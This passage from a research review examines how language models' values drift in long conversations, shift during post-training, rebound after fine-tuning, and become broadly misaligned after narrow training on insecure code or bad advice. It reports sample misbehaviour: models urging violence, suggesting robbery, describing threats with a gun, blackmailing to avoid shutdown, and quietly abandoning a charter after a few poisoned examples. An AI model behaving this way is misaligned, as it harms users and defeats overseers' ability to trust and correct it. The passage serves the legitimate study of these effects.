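margin = Σ [φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)]

where φ is the position along the direction. A negative margin means that the false answers now look factual.

Lampinen and colleagues replayed two written conversations as if the model had taken part in them. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it promoted the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. In both, the margin stayed positive for general facts but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The answers also changed. Gemma 3 27B answered 77.8 per cent of the questions about chakras correctly with no earlier text, and none after the conversation.

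The 12-billion-parameter model showed similar but somewhat weaker changes, and the 4-billion one showed little change. This comparison is cleaner than most because it uses one model family and the same conversations, but it covers only three sizes and two unusual conversations. The smallest model may have changed little because it followed the conversations poorly, since a model that doesn't understand that it has called itself a god won't adjust its answers to match.

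The results also fit a change of role better than a change of belief. When the researchers scripted a debate in which the model argued both sides of whether it was conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story had much less effect than a conversation in which the model itself appeared to make the claims. The questions concerned what the researchers counted as facts, though whether a model has experiences is contested. An "ethics" direction also flipped, but only in a test where the user told the model to give the opposite of its real answers.

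### Learning from context

Lampinen and colleagues connect their result to a broader finding that larger models are usually better at learning from the text in their context. This ability lets a model pick up a new task from a few examples, but it also makes the model more vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills the prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions.

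A model's ability to learn from context could make its persona either more or less stable. Suppose a system prompt describes a patient tutor, and the earlier turns show that tutor at work. A model that learns better from context should keep to this role more reliably. But if the user spends thirty turns coaxing the tutor into another character, the same model should also follow that change more closely. On this account, greater capability strengthens the effect of context on a persona, and the content of the conversation determines whether that effect maintains the persona or changes it.

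This explains why, in the nine-model study, the large models drifted after inventing personal histories, while the small models mostly kept repeating that they were an AI. It also fits the change with size in Gemma 3, and the larger gaps in the bigger Mistral and Cohere models after they read a transcript written in Claude's manner.

It does not explain why GPT-5 changed less than GPT-5-mini, or why GPT-6 hardly changed. Those models surely learn from context at least as well as the smaller or older ones. Their developer may have trained them to use a session's files and instructions without adopting its tone. Such post-training could limit an effect that would otherwise grow with capability.

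Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the hardest models to move in Ko and Geiping's debates and among the easiest to move in the coding session, so the answer can depend heavily on the test. Both results may have the same cause, because the coding transcript came from another Claude model and Haiku may tend towards the manner the two models share. To separate the effects of capability and training, researchers would need to test several sizes of one model family with the same post-training, each in conversations that support its persona and in conversations that undermine it.

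## How post-training sets and shifts values

Training has lasting effects on a model, unlike a long conversation. It gives a model many of the values it shows, and further training can remove them. Researchers know fairly well how models acquire values during post-training, but less about whether larger models keep those values better. The best-known experiments suggest that larger models lose them faster.

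### Stances at checkpoints

For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of models at intervals during post-training and asked each copy the same 550 questions. The questions came from prompts written by people in 75 countries and covered 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. One was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each copy answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probabilities that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The researchers averaged each probability over all of a copy's answers on a topic and treated the three averages as its value on that topic. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o 92 per cent of the time.

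They tracked each probability with two measures:

drift magnitude = probability at the end of a training stage − probability at the start

drift time = steps taken to come close to the highest or lowest point ÷ total steps

If the probability of a neutral answer rises from 0.30 to 0.68, the drift magnitude is 0.38. If it comes within the 95 per cent confidence interval of its peak after 900 of 10,000 steps, the drift time is 0.09.

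A 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had exactly these scores on immigration when it went through supervised fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. It became much more neutral within the first tenth of the training. When the same base model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks and answers, it hardly became more neutral (0.01), but its share of supportive answers rose by 0.15.

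The models learned the slant of their training data. About 72 per cent of the WildChat examples on immigration were neutral, probably because the chatbot in those conversations was GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. In Alpaca, 67 per cent were supportive. Both datasets are used to teach models to follow instructions, and neither was designed to teach a view on immigration.

### What preference optimization adds

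Bhatia and colleagues next applied three preference optimization methods (PPO, direct preference optimization (DPO) and SimPO) using two common datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. PPO is the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback. SimPO resembles DPO but does not compare the model with its starting point, and it mostly stops adjusting the model once the preferred answer leads by a set margin.

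Bhatia and colleagues describe the resulting drift as minimal to none, but their figures are less uniform. The table shows how much the probability of a supportive answer changed on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

The changes on abortion are small, but a rise of 0.27 on climate change is larger than the shift Alpaca produced on immigration. It is fair to say that supervised fine-tuning set most of the profile, but preference optimization also changed it.

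The preference data largely explains why the changes were not larger. In both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually take a similar stance and differ in tone, length or style, so a model trained on them learns little about which stance to take on immigration. To test this explanation, the researchers had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained some models to prefer the supportive answers and others to prefer the opposing ones.

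With this data, DPO raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's support for immigration by 0.53. When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, because the model had rarely given such answers beforehand. SimPO raised support by 0.15. PPO changed support by no more than 0.02 in either direction because it penalizes departures from the starting model. Weakening that penalty allowed larger shifts. Preference optimization can therefore change values considerably, but the usual datasets contain little that would make it do so.

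These findings all concern Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion, a range too narrow to show the effect of scale. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* describes a similar finding in much more capable models. The researchers applied only supervised fine-tuning to pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released models. The two groups behaved very similarly on tests of ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and cheating on a programming task. The researchers had not expected this and caution that it may not hold for other companies' models. The result also shows only which stage produces the behaviour, and values that are easily set at that stage might also be easy to override.

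Controlling values by editing the fine-tuning data is also not simple. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, a Google DeepMind follow-up by the same team, reports that removing examples with an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. Counting the stances in a dataset evidently doesn't fully predict what a model will learn from it.

### Why a small dataset might lose to a large one

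Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that post-training is fragile because it uses so little data. They use the term "elasticity" for a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour.

Ji and colleagues start from the link between prediction and compression. A program can store text compactly by giving short codes to likely words and long codes to unlikely ones. An item with probability p needs about −log₂ p bits, so an item with probability 1/2 needs one bit and an item with probability 1/1,024 needs ten. Training a model to predict text is therefore equivalent to training it to compress text. If a model of limited size has to compress a huge dataset and a tiny one, it saves more space overall by compressing the huge one well. They compare this to a region that invests in its metropolis before its villages.

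Their theorem concerns a large dataset D₁ (pretraining), a small one D₂ (alignment) and a still smaller one D₃ that arrives later. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by that of D₂, and let l be the size of D₃ divided by that of D₂. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses the first two datasets, then

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". As new data arrives, the model's fit to the alignment data changes about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

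Ji and colleagues illustrate this with two springs joined end to end. The same force F acts on both, and each stretches by an amount inversely proportional to its stiffness:

F = k₁ · Δl₁ = k₂ · Δl₂

In the spring analogy, each dataset is a spring. Its size corresponds to the spring's stiffness, and the change in the model's fit to it corresponds to how far the spring stretches. If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times larger than the alignment dataset, the alignment spring stretches 10,000 times as far as the pretraining spring. The analogy is helpful but slightly misleading, because a stretched spring pulls back by itself, while a model stays as it is until somebody trains it again.

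The theorem relies on strong assumptions. It treats a dataset as a branching tree of possible texts, which the model captures perfectly down to some depth and not at all below it. It also assumes that the probabilities in every dataset's tree follow the same heavy-tailed curve, a Pareto distribution. Ji and colleagues call this second assumption their main theoretical limitation.

A more serious problem is that the theorem assumes the model is fitted to all three datasets together. In practice, fine-tuning comes last, without the pretraining data, so the order of training ought to matter, but the theorem doesn't account for it. Confusingly, the paper also defines a higher γ as better compression but discusses a rise in γ as a loss. The theorem is best read as a reason to expect fragility rather than a proof of it. It gives no reason to expect more fragility in larger models, because the ratio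 k depends only on the amounts of data.

### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, resistance, is that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour. They saved three checkpoints during the fine-tuning of each of three Llama models and collected answers from each checkpoint. They then trained later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers, and the reverse. Training loss was lower in all 27 comparisons when the later checkpoint was trained on the earlier one's answers.

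Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, whichever model is learning them. If early checkpoints write more predictable text, moving a model back towards an earlier checkpoint will look easier even without any pull towards pretraining.

"Resistance" here means only staying near pretrained behaviour, good or bad, so a model that learned to be abusive in pretraining would resist becoming polite. It doesn't imply that the model is defending its principles, and it is unrelated to the stated aversion to changed values that *Utility Engineering* reported in larger models.

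Rebound is the prediction that a fine-tuned model returns quickly to its pretrained behaviour when training reverses direction, and that more fine-tuning makes the return faster. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. In one task the models continued film reviews, with favourable or unfavourable examples, and in the other they answered questions, with safe or unsafe examples. Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B both behaved as predicted. Models with more positive training performed better at first, but their performance fell faster after a small amount of negative training. The decline later slowed and levelled off.

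The researchers compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. Larger models had a steeper initial fall and a flatter later one. Checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, showed the same pattern between 2 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, with more pretraining leading to a faster rebound. The size trend also held on the film reviews when the researchers used DPO for the reversal, and when they trained on negative examples first and positive ones second.

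The results fit elasticity, but they also fit the simpler explanation that larger and better-trained models usually learn more from each example. Such a model would learn from the negative examples faster and reach its lowest point sooner, producing the same steep fall and early levelling off. Reversing the order does not distinguish between the two explanations, because a fast learner would also be fast in that direction. The safety task is more relevant evidence than the film review task, since writing favourable reviews is hardly a value.

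Ji and colleagues also tested a 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model on the film reviews, and it rebounded too. They did not compare how fast it rebounded with how fast the smaller models did, so the result does not show that rebound is stronger in the larger model.

### Reversal without opposing examples

Training a model on unrelated material can help distinguish between the two explanations. A pull towards pretraining should still appear, but the model cannot quickly learn unsafe answers, because the data contains none.

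Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried this with base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They derived a formula for how an aligned tendency changes during supervised fine-tuning, with one term for the pull of the new data and one for rebound. In its simplest form, the rebound term is

R = −P₊ · Σaᵢ² + P₋ · Σbᵢ²

P₊ is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, and P₋ is the probability that it does not. The aᵢ are the probabilities of each possible next token when the answer will be aligned, and the bᵢ are the corresponding probabilities when it will not be. The sum of squares measures narrowness, and is 1 if the model always uses the same token and 0.1 if it spreads its choices evenly over ten tokens.

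Suppose P₊ is 0.9 and the b-sum is 0.2. If aligned answers are narrow, with an a-sum of 0.8, R is −0.72 + 0.02 = −0.70. If they are varied, with an a-sum of 0.2, R is only −0.16. A negative R pushes the model away from alignment, so a model that has learned one stock refusal should lose it more easily than one that has learned to refuse in many ways.

To test this, the researchers made four sets of safe answers, from a fixed template to a wide variety of styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster, whether the second stage used unsafe answers or Alpaca's ordinary tasks. The Alpaca result seems to favour elasticity, since Alpaca contained nothing unsafe to learn. But all the models had already trained on Alpaca in a warm-up stage, so the second stage returned them to familiar data.

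Huang, Chen and Dong trained models in one direction, then in the opposite direction until they scored about the same as at the start, and then repeated the original training. Models that had received more of the original training relearned it faster, which is why familiar data matters. A model that behaves as it did before fine-tuning therefore still differs from its earlier state, and a developer who checks only its behaviour will miss the difference.

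Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found no reversion under harmless training. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, gave them ordinary post-training, and then trained them on another 728 million tokens of Python tasks and multiple-choice questions. When asked to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, the models answered roughly as they had after post-training. This result is informative only for models whose answers had changed during post-training, because the others had no different earlier answers to return to.

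This result need not contradict Ji and colleagues. Post-training in this study used about 2.15 million conversations, compared with at most 10,000 examples in theirs, and pretraining used less text than is usual for modern models. The ratio k was therefore much smaller, so the theory predicts less fragility. But the result shows that models do not inevitably revert when trained on something else.

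### Making trained values last

If values from a small dataset are easy to displace, one remedy is to teach them earlier and with more text. Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1 per cent of the pretraining data. Before post-training, models trained with these documents made misaligned choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for models trained without them. After identical post-training, and with a prompt telling the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the shares were 9 and 34 per cent. The extra documents lowered average benchmark scores by 2 to 4 percentage points and gave no real protection against later training on narrowly harmful data.

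Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining (midtraining) worked almost as well and cost far less. Anthropic has tried similar methods on its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. In a fictional scenario where an AI can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

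Training on reasons for good conduct also helped more than training on examples alone. Training on about 10,000 cases in which an AI resisted a temptation to misbehave reduced misconduct in similar tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the answers in such cases also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on a much smaller set, in which the model advised users on their own dilemmas, reduced misconduct at least as much.

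The improvements from the documents persisted through reinforcement learning on a model the size of Claude Haiku. But that training also aimed to make the model less harmful, so the result doesn't show whether the improvements would survive training that pushed against them. Kutasov and colleagues say that they have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale. In related tests, Anthropic found that adding midtraining on documents about the intended values worked better than alignment fine-tuning alone at every amount of fine-tuning data, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. These tests did not vary the size of the model.

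However, a value taught in midtraining can apparently fade even when nobody is trying to remove it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about misbehaving AIs made a model less aligned on closely related tests, but that this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. Documents about good behaviour made no substantial difference in more realistic chat and agent tests.

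Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, ran the most demanding test, on models with 12, 27 and about 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who minimize cost. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter called for, so the examples didn't show which motive was right. When the charter and cost later called for different crews, the largest model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time if it had been trained on the charter documents.

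The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with cases in which the dispatcher violated the charter by choosing the cheaper crew. The model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, despite 190 million tokens of midtraining. It still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about the charter would not have revealed the change.

Only 2 per cent of the examples, 164 in all, favoured one motive over the other. The rest fitted both equally well, so it was reasonable for a model to learn from the 164. The test is still realistic, because real training data contains mistakes and a developer cannot rule out that some of them favour the wrong motive.

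The effect of the charter documents also depended on the training method. In a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, they raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without reasoning. When the model did reason, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheaper crew.

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen values if it rewards them directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained an OpenAI model on realistic scenarios that called for traits such as honesty and concern for people's well-being. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*, these scenarios were a small share of the training, yet the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Jagadeesh and colleagues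 report that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. The benchmark count measures how widely the training helped, not how much opposing training it would take to undo it.

### Benign and opposing training at different sizes

At a given size, robustness to harmless training is clearly different from robustness to opposing training. Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models kept their answers through training on hundreds of millions of tokens of coding and multiple-choice questions, but in the rebound experiments, a few hundred or a few thousand contrary examples were enough to change the behavior of models of similar size.

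It is unknown whether robustness to opposing training and robustness to harmless training change in the same way as models grow. Results from the Qwen models suggest that robustness to opposing training falls as models grow from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Baines and colleagues found that contrary examples outweighed midtraining in models with 12, 27 and 110 billion parameters. Because these three models come from two developers and most versions were trained only once, the results are evidence that the weakness persists in larger models, but not that it grows. There is no comparable series for harmless training. Tice and colleagues used one model size, and the two models that Huang, Chen and Dong retrained on Alpaca belong to different families.

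There is some reason to expect larger models' values to be easier to change deliberately but harder to damage by accident. Opposing examples teach different values directly, and a more capable model should need fewer of them to learn. Harmless examples change values only as a side effect, and a capable model that already codes well may need only small weight changes to learn another coding task, so its values may shift less. Baines and colleagues found tentative evidence that larger models are easier to change deliberately. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model did not respond to any amount of the charter documents they tried, while the larger models learned from the documents and then abandoned what they had learned after a few contrary examples.

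## How narrow fine-tuning can change values broadly

Fine-tuning can also change values that don't appear in the training data. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. In the original case, a model trained to write insecure code began to recommend violence in answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some researchers have concluded that larger models are more vulnerable to this, but their evidence includes very few large models.

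### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. They then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and called for the eradication of humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). A copy trained on secure code did not behave this way, so training on code cannot by itself be the cause.

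The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. The usual figure of 20 per cent misaligned answers comes from eight questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that Betley and colleagues chose these eight after seeing which ones produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with the eight questions, 7.5 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2 per cent after training on secure code. Most of the difference came from the questions about the model's one wish and about ruling the world, and hardly any came from the question in which a user has had enough of their husband.

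Other kinds of bad data have the same effect. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with either correct or incorrect answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the incorrect answers in any one subject made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

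Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers affected it about as much as it affected the ordinary version, so emergent misalignment is more than the loss of trained refusals.

### A persona that training strengthens

The leading explanation is that narrow training strengthens a general persona. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, some of them malicious. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to write insecure code, so giving that character more influence over the model's output makes the training examples more probable. The same character also gives bad answers about money, marriage and government, so the model becomes broadly misaligned even though the examples covered only code.

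Wang and colleagues looked for such a persona inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into a few active "features" from a set of about 2.1 million. Many features respond to a recognisable kind of text. The researchers found the features that had become more active after fine-tuning on bad answers, then steered the model by adding a feature's direction to its internal activity to strengthen the feature, or subtracting it to weaken the feature.

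One feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. When reasoning models were rewarded for bad answers, their chains of thought sometimes described them as having a "bad boy" persona.

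The weakening experiment is the most important of these results because it shows that the fine-tuned model's misbehaviour depends to some extent on the feature. Strengthening the feature shows only that it can cause bad behaviour.

Training on bad advice also weakens features associated with the model's normal role. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the feature whose activity fell most is especially active at the start of an assistant's reply. Restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models. Suppressing such features in the original model generally did much less to cause misalignment. Losing the default persona therefore does not seem to be enough to misalign a model, which fits the earlier finding that distance from the Assistant on the Assistant Axis is not harmful in itself.

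The persona evidence extends to open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. About a fifth of the features they selected as plausible causes of misalignment produced it when strengthened, while randomly chosen features almost never did. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning on bad advice.

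They then searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated these features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had generated from the same content did. This may be because the training has to show an assistant answering like a villain, although the model-generated phrasing could also be responsible.

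### How far the change spreads

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the harm from fine-tuning was concentrated on prompts similar to the training data, whereas one might expect a model to misbehave everywhere if fine-tuning simply switched on an evil persona. Before fine-tuning, they recorded each model's internal activity on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts, and measured each test prompt's distance from the centre of the training set. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts received more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

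Presenting the same content as code instead of advice also reduced misalignment by about half on average. The internal direction associated with misalignment differed between some datasets. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the directions produced by medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, while those produced by medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent, whereas removing the medical-advice direction lowered it to 1.3 per cent.

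This is good evidence against a single direction of misalignment shared by all datasets, but weaker evidence against personas, because different data could strengthen different personas. Wang and colleagues had already found ten features that controlled misalignment, several related to sarcasm, and had shown that models misbehaved in different ways after different training. A persona could also appear most strongly in situations like those in which the model learned it.

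Li and colleagues argue against this by comparing fine-tuned models with models prompted to be evil. In three of the four models, the prompt did not produce a strong tendency for harm to fall with distance. In the fourth, Olmo, it did, with a correlation of −0.66, almost the same as after fine-tuning. The correlations also look stronger than they would for individual prompts, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the network layer with the best result.

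Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied the same question with two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. A model's activity on a test question before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how harmful or misaligned its answers later became. Fine-tuning also shifted the activity on training and test prompts in similar directions, more so for test prompts that had overlapped more with the training prompts before fine-tuning. How a model first represents a question therefore helps determine whether fine-tuning changes the model's answer to it.

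One study fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had written on a public question-and-answer site. Training on the answers that readers had voted down made the models broadly misaligned, but so did training on the most popular answers, though to a lesser degree. Some of the harm may therefore come from fine-tuning in general, which can damage earlier safety training whatever the new data contains. Without a control model trained on good data, researchers would count this damage as emergent misalignment.

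### Thirteen models and 240 prompts

Schreiber and Goldstein used such a control in their comparison of model sizes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on either secure or insecure code. They gave each version 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories, including deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Each version completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned.

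One of the sentences began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed it with "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described tracking the person down and threatening them with a gun.

The measure of emergent misalignment is the difference between the two versions:

gap = average score after secure code − average score after insecure code

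A positive gap means the insecure code did more harm than the secure code. The researchers trained each open model twice, with different random seeds, which control the chance elements of training. They counted the effect as consistent if the gap was statistically significant both times. The table shows the results for the open models, with an asterisk marking each significant gap.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
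|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37* |
| Qwen3 30B Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 0.07 | not available |
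| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Only two of the 12 open models showed the effect with both seeds, and each has more than 200 billion parameters. GPT-4o had a gap of 2.38, and the correlation between model size and gap was 0.67 when it was included. The researchers suggest that a model may need a certain capacity before the effect reliably appears.

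In another experiment, training the 12 open models on reckless medical advice made all of them misaligned on the 240 prompts, and the correlation between misalignment and model size rose to 0.90. But the prompts include categories on harm and human safety, which are close to what reckless medical advice teaches. Larger models may have scored worse partly because they learned the training data better, which would be less surprising than a change in unrelated values.

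### How strong the evidence on size is

The correlation for code depends on the largest models. Among the nine open models with 120 billion parameters or fewer, the published gaps correlate with size at only about 0.3, which could easily be chance with so few models. Of the four larger models, two are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 that share their pretraining, and one is GPT-4o, whose size of 200 billion parameters is an outside estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the two models with the largest gaps, or differences between model families, could explain the correlation.

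Models of the same size also gave different results. Llama 3.1 70B had a large gap with one seed, while Llama 3.3 70B Instruct had a small gap in the opposite direction. The two DeepSeek versions differed by about two points on average. Post-training may explain some of this, but its effect was inconsistent, since the base version changed more at 30 billion parameters and the post-trained version changed more at 671 billion.

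Two seeds are too few to reliably classify a model as consistent. Llama 3.1 70B narrowly missed significance with its first seed, with a p-value of 0.051 against a cutoff of 0.05. A slightly lower p-value would have made it a third consistent case and moved the apparent size threshold from above 200 billion parameters to 70 billion.

Learning rates are a more serious problem. A learning rate sets how far each training step changes the weights, and the researchers chose a different one for each model, following common rules for models of different sizes. This is reasonable, because one rate rarely suits every model. But in their own experiment with GPT-4o, a lower rate removed most of the effect, so if the rules gave large models rates that were relatively high for their size, learning rate could produce a correlation between the effect and model size.

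Schreiber and Goldstein also measured size by total parameters. Counting only the parameters active for each token would make Qwen3 235B smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

By contrast, an earlier study by Craig Dickson found less misalignment in larger models. It tested models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and the correlation of −0.63 was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Schreiber and Goldstein regard the two results as compatible, since misalignment rates were low throughout Dickson's study and an effect that appears only above a threshold of more than 200 billion parameters would not show up in smaller models. That is possible, but if so, most researchers cannot check the claim about size, because they cannot afford to train models that large.

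### Models that began better aligned

Schreiber and Goldstein also report that models that started with higher alignment scores saw those scores fall more when trained on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60. The pattern held when they adjusted for model size.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the starting score is part of both quantities. Suppose that the scores before and after training had nothing to do with each other but were equally spread out. The correlation between the starting score and the change would then be

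−1/√2 ≈ −0.71

A model that starts near the top of the alignment scale can also lose more points. Starting alignment did not predict the gap between the versions fine-tuned on insecure and secure code (the correlation was only −0.15). The researchers conclude that well-aligned models may lose more from any fine-tuning, while insecure code does about the same additional harm to each model. This gives little reason to think that good values make a model especially vulnerable to emergent misalignment.

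### Size in other experiments

Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 13 datasets, using the same training settings throughout. They measured eight behaviours, including deception, flattery and discrimination, on 3,202 test items, and left out items from the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, the score is

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

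If a model deceives in 10 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning and 28 per cent afterwards, the shift is 0.18 / 0.90, or 0.2. Dividing by the largest possible increase, here 0.90, adjusts for behaviours that are already common and so have less room to increase.

| Model | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 |
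| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 |

The amount of change had no clear relationship with model size. The two Gemma 3 models changed by about the same amount, and Qwen3 32B changed slightly less than Qwen3 8B. The two newest models changed least, which could mean that recent post-training makes values more robust. But the researchers suspect a technical cause for Qwen3.8. They trained small add-on weights called adapters, and in 48 of the model's 64 layers these did not modify the part that combines information from different tokens. Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability, since its benchmark scores fell by almost seven percentage points. The researchers also used only one random seed for each model and dataset.

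None of these models is large enough to test a threshold of 200 billion parameters, but the results show that the effect can occur well below that size. Vetter and colleagues also found this. Their models gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time after training on bad medical, legal or security advice, while their controls almost never did. Any threshold must therefore be specific to insecure code or to the way the models were trained. Vetter and colleagues made about 340 weight updates from 5,400 examples, while Schreiber and Goldstein used the same number of examples in larger batches and made 43 updates.

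The threshold is doubtful even for insecure code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) notes that the effect was replicated in Qwen2.5 Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters.

Evidence from the Qwen3 family conflicts on whether narrow fine-tuning changes larger models more. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which training on bad medical advice led Qwen3 32B to give misaligned answers about 42 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 9 per cent for Qwen3 8B. Domingues and colleagues found slightly more change in the 8B model. The Qwen Team used distillation to train the smaller model but not the larger one, so neither comparison isolates the effect of size.

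In a related experiment, *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the models' own responses to harmful requests, using the word "Excellent" as a fixed cue. The larger the model, the more its misalignment increased. The paper attributes this to larger models responding more strongly to text in their context, which gives the training a stronger signal. Small models also complied with more harmful requests at the start, which left less room for an increase. Unlike training on insecure code, this method depends on the model's response to a cue and needs no bad examples from outside.

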